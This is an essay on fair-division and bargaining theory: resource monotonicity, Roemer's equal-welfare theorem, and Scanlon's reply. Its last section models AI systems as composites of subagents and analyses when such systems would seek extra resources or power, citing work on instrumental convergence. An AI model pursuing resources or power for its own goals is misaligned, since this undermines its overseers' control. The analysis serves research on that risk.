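The weakness of these rules is their arbitrary reference bundle. The arbitrator can avoid comparing utilities, but he has to pick the bundle, and in the table his choice determines whether Alice gets 4.8 tasks or 4 from the same hardware. Thomson describes alternatives that also preserve resource monotonicity. In one, the arbitrator fixes a list of prices and measures an agent's welfare by the budget that would make the agent equally well off at those prices, but the prices are also arbitrary.

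The argument for using a single good as the reference is stronger if that good is an obvious yardstick, as money might be. Bhaskar Dutta and Rajiv Vohra proved in 1993 that the resulting rule is the only efficient one, up to allocations between which all agents are indifferent, that gives agents equal amounts when the yardstick good is the only thing to share and makes nobody worse off when the set of possible welfare levels expands, whether through more goods or better technology. Their result requires that enough of the yardstick good can compensate any agent for the lack of everything else, which is not true of Alice's processors.

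### How much the theorem rules out

Moulin and Thomson proved that every efficient rule with an equal-division guarantee makes some agent worse off for some preferences and some increase in the stock. Their theorem does not show how often this happens or how much the agent loses. When preferences make goods normal and gross substitutes, the equal-income market rule is efficient, meets the equal-division guarantee, and never makes anyone worse off when the stock grows. An arbitrator dividing furniture between siblings could reasonably use that rule and accept a small risk that an extra item will make one of them worse off.

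Even when items are substitutes, fair shares and resource monotonicity can conflict if the items are chores. For chores, resource monotonicity requires that nobody benefit when there is more work to do. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) proves that with additive utilities, two or more agents and two or more chores, no efficient rule that selects one outcome can both satisfy this requirement and guarantee that nobody does worse than with an equal share of every chore.

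We can see this with two people. Washing the dishes would take Alice 1 hour and Bob 4, and cleaning the windows would take Alice 4 hours and Bob 1. If only the windows need cleaning, the guarantee means that Bob does at most half of them, so Alice works for at least 2 hours. Adding the dishes must not benefit her, so she must still work for at least 2 hours. By the same argument, starting with only the dishes, Bob must also work for at least 2 hours. But if Alice washes the dishes and Bob cleans the windows, each works for only 1 hour. Alice is then better off than when there were only windows to clean, because Bob cleans them in exchange for her washing the dishes. An efficient rule might therefore give her an incentive to create more chores.

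An arbitrator could also give up efficiency. Equal division satisfies the guarantee and resource monotonicity, but on the original server each agent completes three tasks instead of four. This is not even weakly Pareto optimal, because (4, 4) is better than (3, 3) for both agents. For a cake that people must divide into connected pieces, *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* proposes weakly Pareto optimal rules as a compromise. The modified cut-and-choose is monotonic and proportional for two people, but in 2017 the paper left open whether any weakly Pareto optimal rule has both properties for more than two.

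Another way to avoid the conflict is to let the outcome depend on history. The theorem excludes this by assuming that a rule considers only the preferences and the current stock. If the old allocation is binding, as a contract was for Anna and Ben, both agents stay at 4 tasks, because Alice cannot use more processors without more memory. She may object to running only 4 tasks when two people starting today with the same hardware would run 6 and 3.

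### Better technology instead of more goods

Improvements in technology can also make everyone better off in principle while hurting some people in practice, but in this case a fair guarantee and gains for everyone are sometimes compatible. Thomson describes a result by Moulin about people who share a stock of one input and can turn it into one output, such as flour into bread. If the technology never has decreasing returns, there is essentially one efficient rule under which better technology hurts nobody and everyone does at least as well as he would with an equal share of the flour and free use of the oven. Under this rule, everyone is as well off as he would be if he started with an equal share of the flour and could exchange it for bread at a fixed number of loaves per kilogram, the same for everyone.

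The prospects are worse with many goods and a long horizon. Since John Hicks in 1941, economists have hoped that everyone gains in the end, even if some people lose at each step. Xu and Yoshihara (2025) tested this hope in *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?* In their model, each generation is one person, who works when young and lives on savings when old. Everyone has the same preferences, and the technology can change from one period to the next. They required that if the economy grows and eventually settles down, every generation from some point on be better off than the first.

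They proved that no rule meets this requirement if it is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than he would be on his own. Competitive markets satisfy both conditions, so they fail the requirement. The result is surprising because the requirement allows temporary losses and tastes do not differ the way Alice's and Bob's do.

Xu and Yoshihara's theorem shows that no rule of this kind succeeds in every growing economy. This is narrower than their conclusion that markets with technological progress unavoidably leave some people behind, and it doesn't show that later generations lose in most growing economies. Each generation in the model is a single person, so the result concerns whole generations being left behind. It doesn't apply directly to workers who lose their jobs to a new machine while their neighbours gain.

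## Roemer's argument from growth for all to equal welfare

Rules that measure welfare in copies of a reference bundle ensure that growth hurts no one, and the arbitrator does not need to compare people's utilities. In 1986 the economist John Roemer argued that one further requirement, which sounds like mere consistency, excludes these rules. An efficient rule that meets this requirement and never lets growth hurt anyone must make utilities equal.

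Egalitarians debate whether a society should make its members equally well off or give them equal resources to use as they like. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for equal resources in 1981, partly because of the problem of expensive tastes. If someone learns to love rare wine and is miserable without it, equal welfare requires the others to pay for the wine. Roemer (1986) replied in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* that the two ideals are the same if we understand resources broadly enough.

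### The axioms

Roemer's rules divide any number of goods between people with any concave utility functions. Chen and Maskin list five axioms in his theorem:

- Pareto efficiency.
- Symmetry: people with the same utility function end up equally well off.
- Continuity: a small change in the economy does not cause a jump in the outcome.
- Resource monotonicity: nobody's utility falls when the stock grows.
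- Consistency of resource allocation across dimension, or CONRAD: once the rule has divided some of the goods, the rest make up a smaller economy, and the rule must divide them as it would if it met that smaller economy on its own.

The only rule that satisfies all five is the one that divides the goods efficiently and gives everyone the same utility.

The first four axioms leave much more room, since reference-bundle rules satisfy them all. CONRAD is what excludes those rules.

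### Corn and a hidden resource

Roemer motivated CONRAD with a story that he also used in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). Andrea and Bob divide some corn, and Bob gets less utility from it than Andrea does. Someone who believes in equal resources may see no reason to give him more corn. But suppose Bob gets less utility because his body has fewer endorphins. If endorphins are a resource, Bob has fewer resources than Andrea and has a claim to compensation.

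For example, suppose there are 5 sacks of corn, and c sacks give Andrea a utility of 2√c and Bob a utility of √c. If they get 2.5 sacks each, their utilities are 3.16 and 1.58. Equal welfare gives Andrea 1 sack and Bob 4, so both have a utility of 2.

A more detailed description of the same situation includes two substances, one that only Andrea's body can use and one that only Bob's can use. Andrea's utility is √(ca), where a is the amount of her substance, and Bob's is √(cb), where b is the amount of his. There are 4 units of hers and 1 unit of his. An efficient rule gives each of them all of their own substance, so c sacks of corn are again worth 2√c to Andrea and √c to Bob. CONRAD therefore requires the rule to divide the corn in the same way under both descriptions.

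A reference-bundle rule does not satisfy CONRAD. When corn is the only good, the reference has to be some amount of corn, and each person gets 2.5 sacks. When the two substances are also on the list, suppose the reference is one unit of each good. Then k copies of the reference are worth k to either person, and the rule gives Andrea 1 sack and Bob 4. So Bob gets more corn if he lacks a resource, but not if he has a taste with the same effect on his utility. Dworkin wanted to draw roughly this distinction, and CONRAD does not allow it.

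The axiom applies to much more than corn. Howe's *Sections and Extensions of Concave Functions* gives conditions under which we can obtain several utility functions over the same goods from one function over a longer list of goods, by fixing the extra goods at different amounts. When the conditions hold, we can redescribe a difference in taste as a difference in how much of the extra goods people have. CONRAD then requires the rule to give the same result whichever description is true. Chen and Maskin note that, for the economies Roemer considers, the axiom implies welfarism, the principle that only the feasible utilities and the disagreement point count. De Clippel goes further and calls the two equivalent, with CONRAD probably harder to interpret.

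### From consistency to equal utilities

Given welfarism, the rest of the proof is short. Take three economies, each with 5 sacks of corn.

| Economy | Worth of c sacks to Andrea | Worth of c sacks to Bob | Why both must get 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2c, but never more than 2 | The same | They are identical, and there is enough corn for both to reach 2 |
| B | 2c, but never more than 2 | c/2, but never more than 2 | The feasible set is the same square as in A |
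| C | 2√c | √c | Any amount of corn is worth at least as much to each of them as in B |

Resource monotonicity is about extra goods, but only the utility functions change between B and C. CONRAD lets us treat this change as the addition of two new goods. One makes corn more enjoyable and can be used only by Andrea. Some concave utility function over corn and this good matches her row B function when she has none of the good and her row C function when she has one unit. The other good does the same for Bob. Moving from B to C then amounts to adding the two goods, so by resource monotonicity neither person's utility can fall below 2. In C, neither can get more than 2 unless the other gets less than 2, so the rule must give Andrea 1 sack and Bob 4.

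For any other economy, we find the efficient division with equal utilities (t, t) and start from a square with its corner at that point. This is Kalai's proof for the egalitarian solution, applied to economies instead of feasible sets. The argument needs CONRAD to extend beyond A, because CONRAD makes the rule treat B like A although Bob needs four times as much corn in B, and it lets us treat a better use of corn as an increase in goods.

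### Whose axioms are they?

In *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon replied that Roemer had built welfare into the axioms by stating both Pareto efficiency and resource monotonicity in terms of utility. Anyone who wants to equalise resources needs some way of saying that one bundle is larger than another, and assuming that the larger bundle is the one with more utility begs the question. Scanlon suggested stating the axioms in terms of bundle size instead. An allocation would be inefficient if another gave someone a larger bundle and nobody a smaller one, and nobody's bundle could shrink when the stock grew.

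The substitutes are much easier to satisfy. Suppose we measure a bundle on Alice and Bob's server by counting its units. When the supply of processors doubled under the equal-income market rule, Bob went from 8 units of memory and 4 of processor to 6 of memory and 12 of processor. His bundle grew from 12 units to 18, so the rule passes Scanlon's test, even though he ran fewer tasks.

This is a crude way to measure size, since Bob gains nothing from nine processors he can't use. Scanlon allows that on plausible assumptions about size and utility, the resource versions may imply Roemer's. But he denies that Roemer's versions are part of the idea of equal resources. Someone who accepts that idea could think it too optimistic to promise that economic development will never lower anyone's utility.

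Scanlon's objection to CONRAD seems to me the more damaging one for the theorem, since the axiom applies regardless of why two economies have the same utilities. He describes three ways in which the extra goods might be related to people's preferences for the others. People might have the same preferences for the others whatever amount of the extra goods they had. The goods might go together like crackers and cheese, for someone who enjoys certain crackers only with certain cheeses. Or the extra goods might work like endorphins. Only the last case fits Roemer's story, but CONRAD applies to all three. Scanlon concludes that the most natural reason to accept so broad an axiom is the belief that utility sums up everything that matters for justice, a belief that defenders of equal resources reject.

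Roemer could reply that the model cannot distinguish the three cases, so a rule meant to catch hidden resources has to treat them all alike. Scanlon compares this to what lawyers call overbreadth. The reply would persuade only someone who accepts both the moral of the endorphin story and the restriction to models in which goods have no names.

Behind this is the harder question of what counts as a resource. If everything that affects utility counts, equalizing resources means equalizing welfare, and Roemer is right. If only the items on some list count, someone has to defend the list, most naturally by pointing to what people want. Roemer worried that a list would impose values on people who do not share them.

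Scanlon answers that people with different preferences still share general interests, such as food, shelter, education and the freedom to practise a religion, and that a list is fair if it measures how well people can pursue these. His best example is a believer whose faith is burdensome or makes him feel guilty, and who might have had a different faith if he had grown up elsewhere. Equal welfare would treat this as bad luck and compensate him. Scanlon finds that odd, because the believer holds his faith because he thinks it is right and does not see it as a misfortune. But it is hard to imagine Bob objecting on those grounds to compensation for his endorphin levels.

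Roemer and Scanlon disagree less about the conclusion than this suggests. Roemer inferred from his theorem that a theory of justice has to consider the names of goods (which goods people are sharing) as well as the utility they produce, not that society should equalise welfare. Scanlon agrees, and thinks defenders of equal resources would have agreed from the start.

Roemer also said that he was describing the ideal allocation and leaving aside incentives and the institutions that would bring it about. This weakens his case for resource monotonicity, because without an appeal to incentives he has only the argument from fairness, which Scanlon questions.

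### Better technology in place of consistency

Chen and Maskin derived equal utilities without CONRAD. In their model, two agents divide a fixed stock of inputs, and each uses his share to produce output privately. Utility depends on output, but the agents bargain over inputs because output may not be verifiable. The egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies Pareto efficiency, weak symmetry and technological monotonicity.

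Weak symmetry applies only if the two utility functions are identical, so it does not assume welfarism. Suppose one unit of a good is available, and agent 1's utility from x is 2x up to a quarter of a unit and ⅔x + ⅓ after that. Agent 2's is ⅔x up to three quarters and 2x − 1 after that. However they divide the unit, their utilities add up to 1, so the feasible set is a symmetric triangle, and Nash's symmetry axiom requires a utility of ½ for each. An equal split of the good gives them utilities of ⅔ and ⅓, which weak symmetry permits because their utility functions differ.

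The corn example shows how the proof works. Andrea now produces 2√c units of output from c sacks, Bob produces √c, and each person's utility equals their output.

1. Start by giving both of them the same imaginary technology w. It produces 2 units from the first sack, nothing more from the next three, and another 0.2 from the fifth. No division of the 5 sacks produces more than 4 units in total, and (2, 2) is possible, so weak symmetry and efficiency select (2, 2).
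2. Make Bob's technology worse, so that he produces w(c) or √c, whichever is lower. He now needs 4 sacks to produce 2 units. Neither agent can gain from this, since going back to w would be an improvement that hurt him. But (2, 2) is still possible if Andrea takes 1 sack and Bob 4, so an efficient rule must select it.
3. Replace both technologies with the real ones. Neither agent now produces less from any amount of corn, so neither can end up below 2. In the real problem, (2, 2) is the only outcome that gives both at least 2.

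An equal split of the corn fails at step 2 because Andrea would use only one of her 2.5 sacks, while Bob, who would produce 1.58 units, could use the rest. Starting from the equal split and sharing the gains over it equally violates technological monotonicity. At step 2 it gives about (2.04, 1.62), so Andrea would gain from the decline in Bob's technology and lose if it were restored.

The proof needs the technology w, which gives no return on the middle sacks and a small one on the last. If each extra sack added something, but less than the one before, an equal split of a single good would satisfy all three axioms. The theorem therefore depends on increasing returns, as Chen and Maskin acknowledge. It still holds if they allow only quasiconcave technologies, such as w. With a quasiconcave technology, a mixture of two input bundles never produces less than the worse of the two.

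The two theorems compare as follows:

| | Roemer | Chen and Maskin |
|---|---|---|
| What must not hurt anyone | A larger stock of goods | A better technology, with the stock fixed |
| Other axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, continuity, CONRAD | Efficiency, weak symmetry |
| Economies covered | Any number of goods, concave utility functions | Two agents, increasing returns and lotteries allowed |

Technological monotonicity gives Chen and Maskin much of what Roemer's proof gets from CONRAD and resource monotonicity together. In both proofs, a change in what someone can get out of a sack of corn counts as growth from which nobody may lose. Both theorems measure loss in utility, and both require a rule to handle a very wide range of economies, including some that no arbitrator will ever face. Chen and Maskin remove the axiom that Scanlon criticised most, but his complaint about utility-based monotonicity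 applies to their axiom too.

Who is responsible for the technology also matters. If Andrea doubles her output per sack to 4√c, the egalitarian solution raises both utilities from 2 to 2.17, and she gives Bob about 0.7 of her one sack of corn. As with Anna's concert, that seems less fair if Andrea spent years on the improvement. The solution also gives her little reason to improve anything. An arbitrator should weigh this against the risk that Bob would sabotage progress that hurt him.

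Chen and Maskin remark that, in the problems they study, utilities can be equalised without explicit comparisons between people. If each agent can imagine his best possible outcome under any technology, we can set the utility of that outcome to 1 for both agents and equalise utilities on that scale. The arbitrator then does not have to judge who is better off, but he still has to decide that the two best outcomes should count the same.

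They also leave open whether the theorem extends to more than two agents. In *Characterizations of Bargaining Solutions in Production Economies with Unequal Skills*, Yoshihara weakened a consistency axiom so that it concerns technological innovations and no longer implies welfarism. He used it to characterise bargaining solutions when people differ in skill.

### How little Nash's axioms require of economies

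Roemer's theorem uses a condition equivalent to welfarism to reach the egalitarian solution. In *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990), he asked what happens to Nash's theorem without welfarism. He restated Nash's four axioms for problems that consist of a list of alternatives, the agents' preferences over lotteries and a disagreement outcome. In this form, the axioms hardly restrict the rule. For any finite number of problems and any choice of an efficient lottery in each, some continuous rule makes those choices and satisfies all four axioms, as long as no axiom directly contradicts the choices.

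Suppose that either Andrea gets a bicycle, or Bob gets a piano, or neither gets anything, and that they can agree on a lottery. We can choose utility units so that each prize is worth 1. The feasible set is then a symmetric triangle, and Nash's axioms give each prize a probability of one half. But the prizes are different, so swapping Andrea and Bob gives a different problem. Symmetry stated for the actual alternatives therefore doesn't apply, and a rule could give Andrea the bicycle with a probability of 70%. Nash's proof relies on symmetry to determine the solution for this kind of triangle, which it no longer does without welfarism.

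de Clippel found a milder way to restore the result. He requires that the outcome not depend on the agents' preferences over things that are not on offer. In the example, the only relevant preference is that Andrea would rather have a higher chance of the bicycle and Bob a higher chance of the piano. Any two people who want their prizes have preferences like that. With this axiom added, and a few standard ones, both prizes must get a probability of one half, and the Nash solution is again the only possible rule. Welfarism then follows from the axioms, and nobody has to assume it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be recovered in the same way if the agents bargain over at least two goods, but not if there is only one.

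Under the new axiom, the agents' attitudes to risk cannot affect the result in problems with three outcomes like this one. De Clippel states this limitation openly so that readers can judge whether to accept it. The axiom is still easier to judge than CONRAD. Roemer had taken his own reconstruction as a sign of "the lengths to which one must go" to keep the standard theorems once economies replace utilities, and de Clippel answers that one complicated reconstruction does not rule out a simpler one. However, his approach leads to the Nash solution, under which growth can hurt people, and does not support equal welfare.

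Roemer later worked on rules that lie between equal resources and equal welfare. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005), in *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, combined impartiality and a degree of priority for the worse off with solidarity, the idea from which Thomson derives resource monotonicity. The rules that satisfy all three equalise some index of resources and welfare. In *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism* (2012), they characterised equal resources and equal welfare together by the axioms of no-domination, solidarity and composition. Both ideals satisfy these axioms, so someone who accepts them still has to choose between the two.

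## Does every subagent of a composite AI gain when the whole expands?

Bargaining theory needs only several sets of preferences, a set of feasible outcomes and a rule for choosing among them, so it can apply within a single machine as well as between people. Some AI researchers therefore model a system as a composite agent, whose choices result from combining several sets of preferences, or subagents. A common worry is that capable AI systems will try to acquire resources because resources help with almost any goal. If such a system is a composite, more resources may benefit the whole without benefiting every subagent.

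### Translating the model

Suppose one AI system controls the server and combines two goals, Alice and Bob. Alice is the goal of running as many of Alice's tasks as possible, and Bob is the goal of running as many of Bob's. The feasible set contains every pair of task counts the system can achieve with its hardware. The combining rule turns the two goals into one plan.

Disagreement is harder to translate to a single machine, because its goals can't go their separate ways as two companies can. If they fail to agree, the system might do nothing, carry on as before, or follow whichever goal controls its output. *Unpacking geometric rationality* (2025), which builds a composite agent step by step from Nash bargaining, treats the choice of this fallback as an open problem. With three or more agents, two might want to cooperate without the third, so each agent's fallback depends on which factions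 would form. The paper simply assumes that everyone acts alone if anyone refuses. Unless stated otherwise, the system in the examples below does nothing if its subagents disagree.

The earlier results then carry over directly. The table covers any growth of the feasible set that leaves the disagreement point fixed.

| Combining rule | Can a subagent lose? | Largest possible loss with two subagents |
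|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum rule | Yes | Its whole gain over disagreement, or more if the rule ignores the disagreement point |
| Nash solution | Yes | Just under half of its gain |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Yes, if another subagent's ideal utility rises | Just under half of its gain |
| Egalitarian and other proportional solutions | No | None |
| Any individually rational rule, with the old outcome as the fallback | No | None |

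### The gain of the whole and the gain of each part

A composite that maximises a fixed score never scores lower when its options grow, because it can still carry out its old plan. The score is the product of the subagents' gains under the Nash solution, their weighted total under the weighted-sum rule, and the smallest gain under the egalitarian solution. Of the three, only the egalitarian solution ensures that no subagent loses when the options grow.

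With 12 extra processors, the Nash solution moves from (4, 4) to (6, 3) and the product rises from 16 to 18. The system would even give up some memory to get the processors. If it kept m units of memory, the Nash solution would be m/2 tasks for Alice and m/4 for Bob, with a product of m²/8. This exceeds 16 as long as m is above 11.3, so the system would give up as much as 0.69 units, although Bob would then run only 2.83 tasks. A composite that maximises the total number of tasks would give up as much as 4 units, a third of its memory, and leave Bob with nothing. An egalitarian composite would give up none, because the processors can't raise the smaller of the two gains.

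A Kalai–Smorodinsky composite has no fixed measure of success. Each subagent gets two thirds of its ideal utility with 12 processors and half with 24, so a composite that judged its success by that fraction would refuse the extra 12 processors even if they were free. The fraction falls only because Alice's ideal utility doubles, so the composite needs another standard for deciding what to acquire.

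Bob can't predict his loss from the weighted-sum rule's choice on the original server. There, the rule selects (4, 4) whenever one of his tasks counts for more than half but less than twice as much as one of Alice's. For all of these weights, it selects (12, 0) once the processors arrive. A composite can therefore treat its two goals evenly for a long time and then abandon one when its resources grow, even though its weights haven't changed.

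### Three ways to decide about the processors

If the system always chooses the plan that maximizes the product of gains, it acquires the processors and Bob loses a task. Bob's loss begins when the processors are offered. If the system can buy them whenever it likes, buying them is already one of its available plans, so its feasible set has grown before it makes the purchase.

Now suppose that each subagent can veto acquisitions and that the Nash solution will divide whatever hardware the system ends up with. Alice votes for the processors, but Bob vetoes them. If the offer were 12 units of memory instead, Alice would veto it. The system turns down both offers, although either would raise its Nash product.

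In the third procedure, the old division is the fallback, so any subagent can insist on keeping its 4 tasks. No subagent can lose from the added processors, but none gains either, because Alice cannot use them without taking memory from Bob. The system might accept the processors for free, but it would decline them at any positive price.

| Procedure | Tasks for Alice and Bob afterwards | Does the system acquire the processors? |
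|---|---|---|
| The product of gains decides | (6, 3) | Yes, at a price of up to 0.69 units of memory |
| Each subagent has a veto, and the Nash solution then divides from (0, 0) | (4, 4) | No, because Bob refuses |
| The old division is the fallback | (4, 4) | Only if they are free |

The second and third procedures differ more when the processors come with some extra memory. If the Nash solution will divide everything afresh, Bob accepts the package only if it includes at least 4 units of memory, enough to bring him back to 4 tasks. If the old division is the fallback, he accepts any amount of extra memory, and a single unit leads to (4.5, 4.25). Without that fallback, Bob's veto blocks some packages that could have benefited both subagents, because he can't rely on a good division afterwards.

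Protecting every subagent can make a system miss gains when offers arrive one at a time. Suppose the third system can buy 12 processors, and later 12 units of memory, each for a small fee. Neither purchase helps any subagent on its own, so the system declines both and stays at (4, 4). With both, it could have reached (8, 8).

These cases show why predictions about AI systems and resources need a premise about how the system decides. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises arguments that infer that an agent will pursue something from the claim that it would help the agent achieve its goals. The second system is a small example of why this inference can fail, since it refuses extra processors that would raise its best product.

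### Committees with vetoes

The third procedure resembles a model that *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) proposes for systems whose preferences have gaps. Suppose someone with a pepperoni pizza won't swap it for mushroom, and with a mushroom pizza won't swap it for pepperoni. No utility function over toppings describes this person, since equal utilities would make them willing to swap either way. But nobody can exploit them, because they never pay for a series of trades that returns them to the pizza they started with. A committee of two describes them well, with one member who cares about pepperoni, one who cares about mushrooms, and a rule that both must consent to any change.

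Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, if there are finitely many options. The number of members needed is the smallest number of rankings such that one option is preferred to another exactly when all of them place it higher. His main real-world example is a financial market, where traders accept only deals that suit them and never spontaneously redistribute their wealth. The market's behaviour therefore depends on who is rich, and so on past trades.

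In a committee like this, no expansion hurts any subagent, because each can insist on what it has. Wentworth also argued that such a committee wastes nothing. Four years later he changed his mind, after Nate Soares objected that the members would sign contracts with each other. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the objection with two people who must share a pizza:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
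|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth to John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they face these two offers equally often. With vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John on average. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

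The contract needs adjusting if one offer is more common than the other. If pepperoni is offered three times as often as anchovy, David would lose by always accepting pepperoni. He can instead give up his veto at random one time in three. The pair then eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom, which they both like less. Each gains ¼ on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that as long as the committee's preferences have gaps of this kind, the members can sign another such contract, so they keep signing until the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser.

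The same reasoning applies to the server. Suppose the system is equally likely to receive 12 processors or 12 units of memory. The subagents can agree in advance that Alice gets everything if processors arrive and Bob gets everything if memory arrives.

| Arrangement | If processors arrive | If memory arrives | Average for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old division as the fallback | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 |
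| Nash solution applied after the arrival | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | 4.5 |
| Advance agreement | (12, 0) | (0, 12) | 6 |

A system that maximises the total number of tasks would do exactly what the advance agreement specifies. If Bob thinks that memory is as likely to arrive as processors, the rule that treats him worst after the processors arrive is the best rule for him beforehand.

Once the probability of processors exceeds two thirds, equal weights leave Bob worse off than keeping the old division would, but some other contract still helps both subagents. If the probability is 90%, for instance, they could agree on (5, 3.5) when processors arrive and (0, 12) when memory does, which gives Alice 4.5 tasks on average and Bob 4.35.

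But this argument works only if the subagents foresee the growth. If Alice and Bob merge into a maximiser with fixed weights when neither expects new hardware, they will choose weights that lead to (4, 4), and Bob will get nothing when processors turn up. The subagents also need similar beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if David and John expected different offers, there might be no contract that both would accept, though bets or insurance might solve this. They list other open problems, including offers whose value changes over time, which would require a contract about policies instead of fixed preferences. They also leave open which maximiser the committee becomes, which they call a bargaining problem.

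The subagents must also be unable to back out. Once processors have arrived, Bob would do better to demand a new division than to honour an agreement that leaves him with nothing. Courts can enforce such a contract between people, but it's less clear what would enforce one between two goals in one machine, unless a designer or a training process builds the agreement in.

### Nash bargaining inside one agent

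Another approach keeps the Nash solution and accepts that the composite is not a utility maximiser. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) uses the title phrase for techniques that tend to maximise the geometric average of some natural quantity, or equivalently its expected logarithm. These include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, in which a gambler maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth.

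In Garrabrant's application to work and leisure, one part of you wants to improve the world and another wants to play video games. *Solving for the optimal work-life balance with geometric rationality* explains that the two parts strike a Nash bargain across all the situations you might have found yourself in. You mostly work in situations where you are unusually well placed to do good, and in return you mostly play in the others. This is the same kind of advance agreement as the one on the server, and it has some of the same drawbacks. The part that wants to play does badly in the situations with the most opportunity, and is repaid only in situations that may never occur.

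An opportunity can cost a subagent something even if it never arrives. *Unpacking geometric rationality* retells Garrabrant's example of a married couple who are choosing a city, treated as one agent with two subagents. Suppose that Boston is worth 6 to the husband and 2 to the wife, and Atlanta 2 to him and 5 to her. If they can't toss a coin, the higher product sends them to Boston. Then the husband hears of a job in San Francisco, worth 10 to him and 2 to her, which he has an 80% chance of getting. They now need a plan for the case where he doesn't get it:

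- With Boston as the backup, their expected utilities are 9.2 and 2, with a product of 18.4.
- With Atlanta as the backup, they are 8.4 and 2.6, with a product of 21.8.

So if the job falls through, the couple will go to Atlanta, and the husband will get 2 instead of the 6 he would have had if he had never heard of the job.

A utility maximiser would not switch its preference between Boston and Atlanta because of a third option that didn't materialise. Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom, which requires this consistency. The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple by selling them Atlanta before the news and Boston after it. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse the second trade, because they still count the chance the husband had. *Unpacking geometric rationality* calls this wisdom but notes a drawback: the couple's decision depends on their past and can change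 whenever they discover a new option. For a subagent, the drawback is that its share depends on past chances, including those that never materialised.

### Composites made of composites

A subagent may itself have subagents, and a gain for the larger one may not reach the smaller ones. *Unpacking geometric rationality* lets groups of subagents bargain by treating the product of the members' utilities as the group's utility. A Nash bargain between groups therefore protects each group's product, and protects the members only through that product. Suppose the system with the goals Alice and Bob is considering a joint project with a second system. If the project moves Alice and Bob from (4, 4) to (6, 3), their product rises from 16 to 18, so their system would count it as a gain and might well join, even though Bob would lose a task.

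In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of larger agents made of smaller ones. He wants the theory to be scale-free, meaning that the objects at every level are of the same kind. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract is not an agent. The weighted-sum rule meets this condition, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Nash bargaining meets it only partly. A product of products is a product, but if we subtract each group's fallback product before multiplying, the result is no longer a plain product of the members' gains.

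Ngo's *Coalitional agency* starts from a similar idea, that the dynamics within one type of agent often appear in other types and at other scales. He says his view is still at an early stage. It assumes that subagents understand their own situation, an assumption he calls speculative, since researchers still dispute whether whole AI systems do.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) later gave a formal version in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to a list of outcomes, and treat a high probability as a preference. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They chose this measure because training rewards a language model for giving a high log-probability to the text it sees. A composite's probability for each outcome is the weighted geometric mean of its members'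 probabilities, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the composite's probabilities than under its own.

For example, suppose two subagents have the same favourite outcome, which each chooses 70% of the time. Each picks its own second choice 29.9% of the time and the other's second choice 0.1% of the time. With equal weights, the composite chooses the shared favourite about 95% of the time, because the geometric mean is low for any outcome that either subagent rarely chooses. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53.

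Lee and colleagues proved that such unanimous gains require at least three outcomes. The gains are impossible if the composite uses the ordinary average of its subagents' probabilities. Using that average amounts to drawing a subagent at random and letting it decide, so in the example each subagent's alternative would come up about 15% of the time, and both would lose heavily. Even with the geometric mean, some sets of subagents can't all gain, whatever their weights.

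They also proved that when a parent gains, its own subagents need not all gain. In the example, the first subagent can be split into two parts of equal weight whose geometric mean reproduces its probabilities exactly. One part chooses the shared outcome 90% of the time and the favourite alternative 10%, and the other chooses them 37% and 63%. The split doesn't change the composite's behaviour. The first part gains about 0.02, but the second falls from −0.66 to −1.14 because it prefers the alternative, which the composite almost never chooses.

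These results cover joining a composite, but not belonging to one that grows. The measure of benefit is also questionable. Subagents gain in this model because, when acting alone, they spread their choices over outcomes they like less, and the composite can concentrate those choices. A subagent that always chose its highest-rated outcome would gain nothing from any composite. The result that a parent's gain may not reach its parts seems more robust, since it also holds in the server example, which uses ordinary utilities.

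### The case that growth suits every subagent

The best argument for unanimous support applies to large expansions. With n subagents, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each at least 1/n of its ideal gain. If an expansion raises every subagent's ideal gain to at least n times its current gain, no subagent can lose. Bob currently has 4 tasks, so he can't lose from an expansion that would let him run 8 by himself, however much it favours Alice.

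*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) reaches the same conclusion for single agents. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power helps with a wide range of goals, but thinks it may predict little, since we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The same difficulty arises with the server, because Alice prefers processors and Bob prefers memory. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Likewise, subagents that disagree over the next 12 processors might all welcome control of a thousand servers with plenty of processors and memory.

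Substitutability also helps, because growth hurts no subagent under the equal-income market rule when the resources are normal goods and gross substitutes. Subagents that foresee growth can agree in advance how to use it, so that each does better on average even if some do worse in each case.

### The case against

The large-expansion argument fails for a composite with fixed weights. With 1,200 units of memory and 2,400 processors, a hundred times the hardware in the earlier example, a system that maximises total tasks runs 1,200 of Alice's and none of Bob's. Many people expect advanced AI systems to be utility maximisers with fixed weights, and Wentworth and Lorell expect committees to become such maximisers. The argument also fails for a subagent that already has most of what it could ever want, because no expansion can double its ideal gain.

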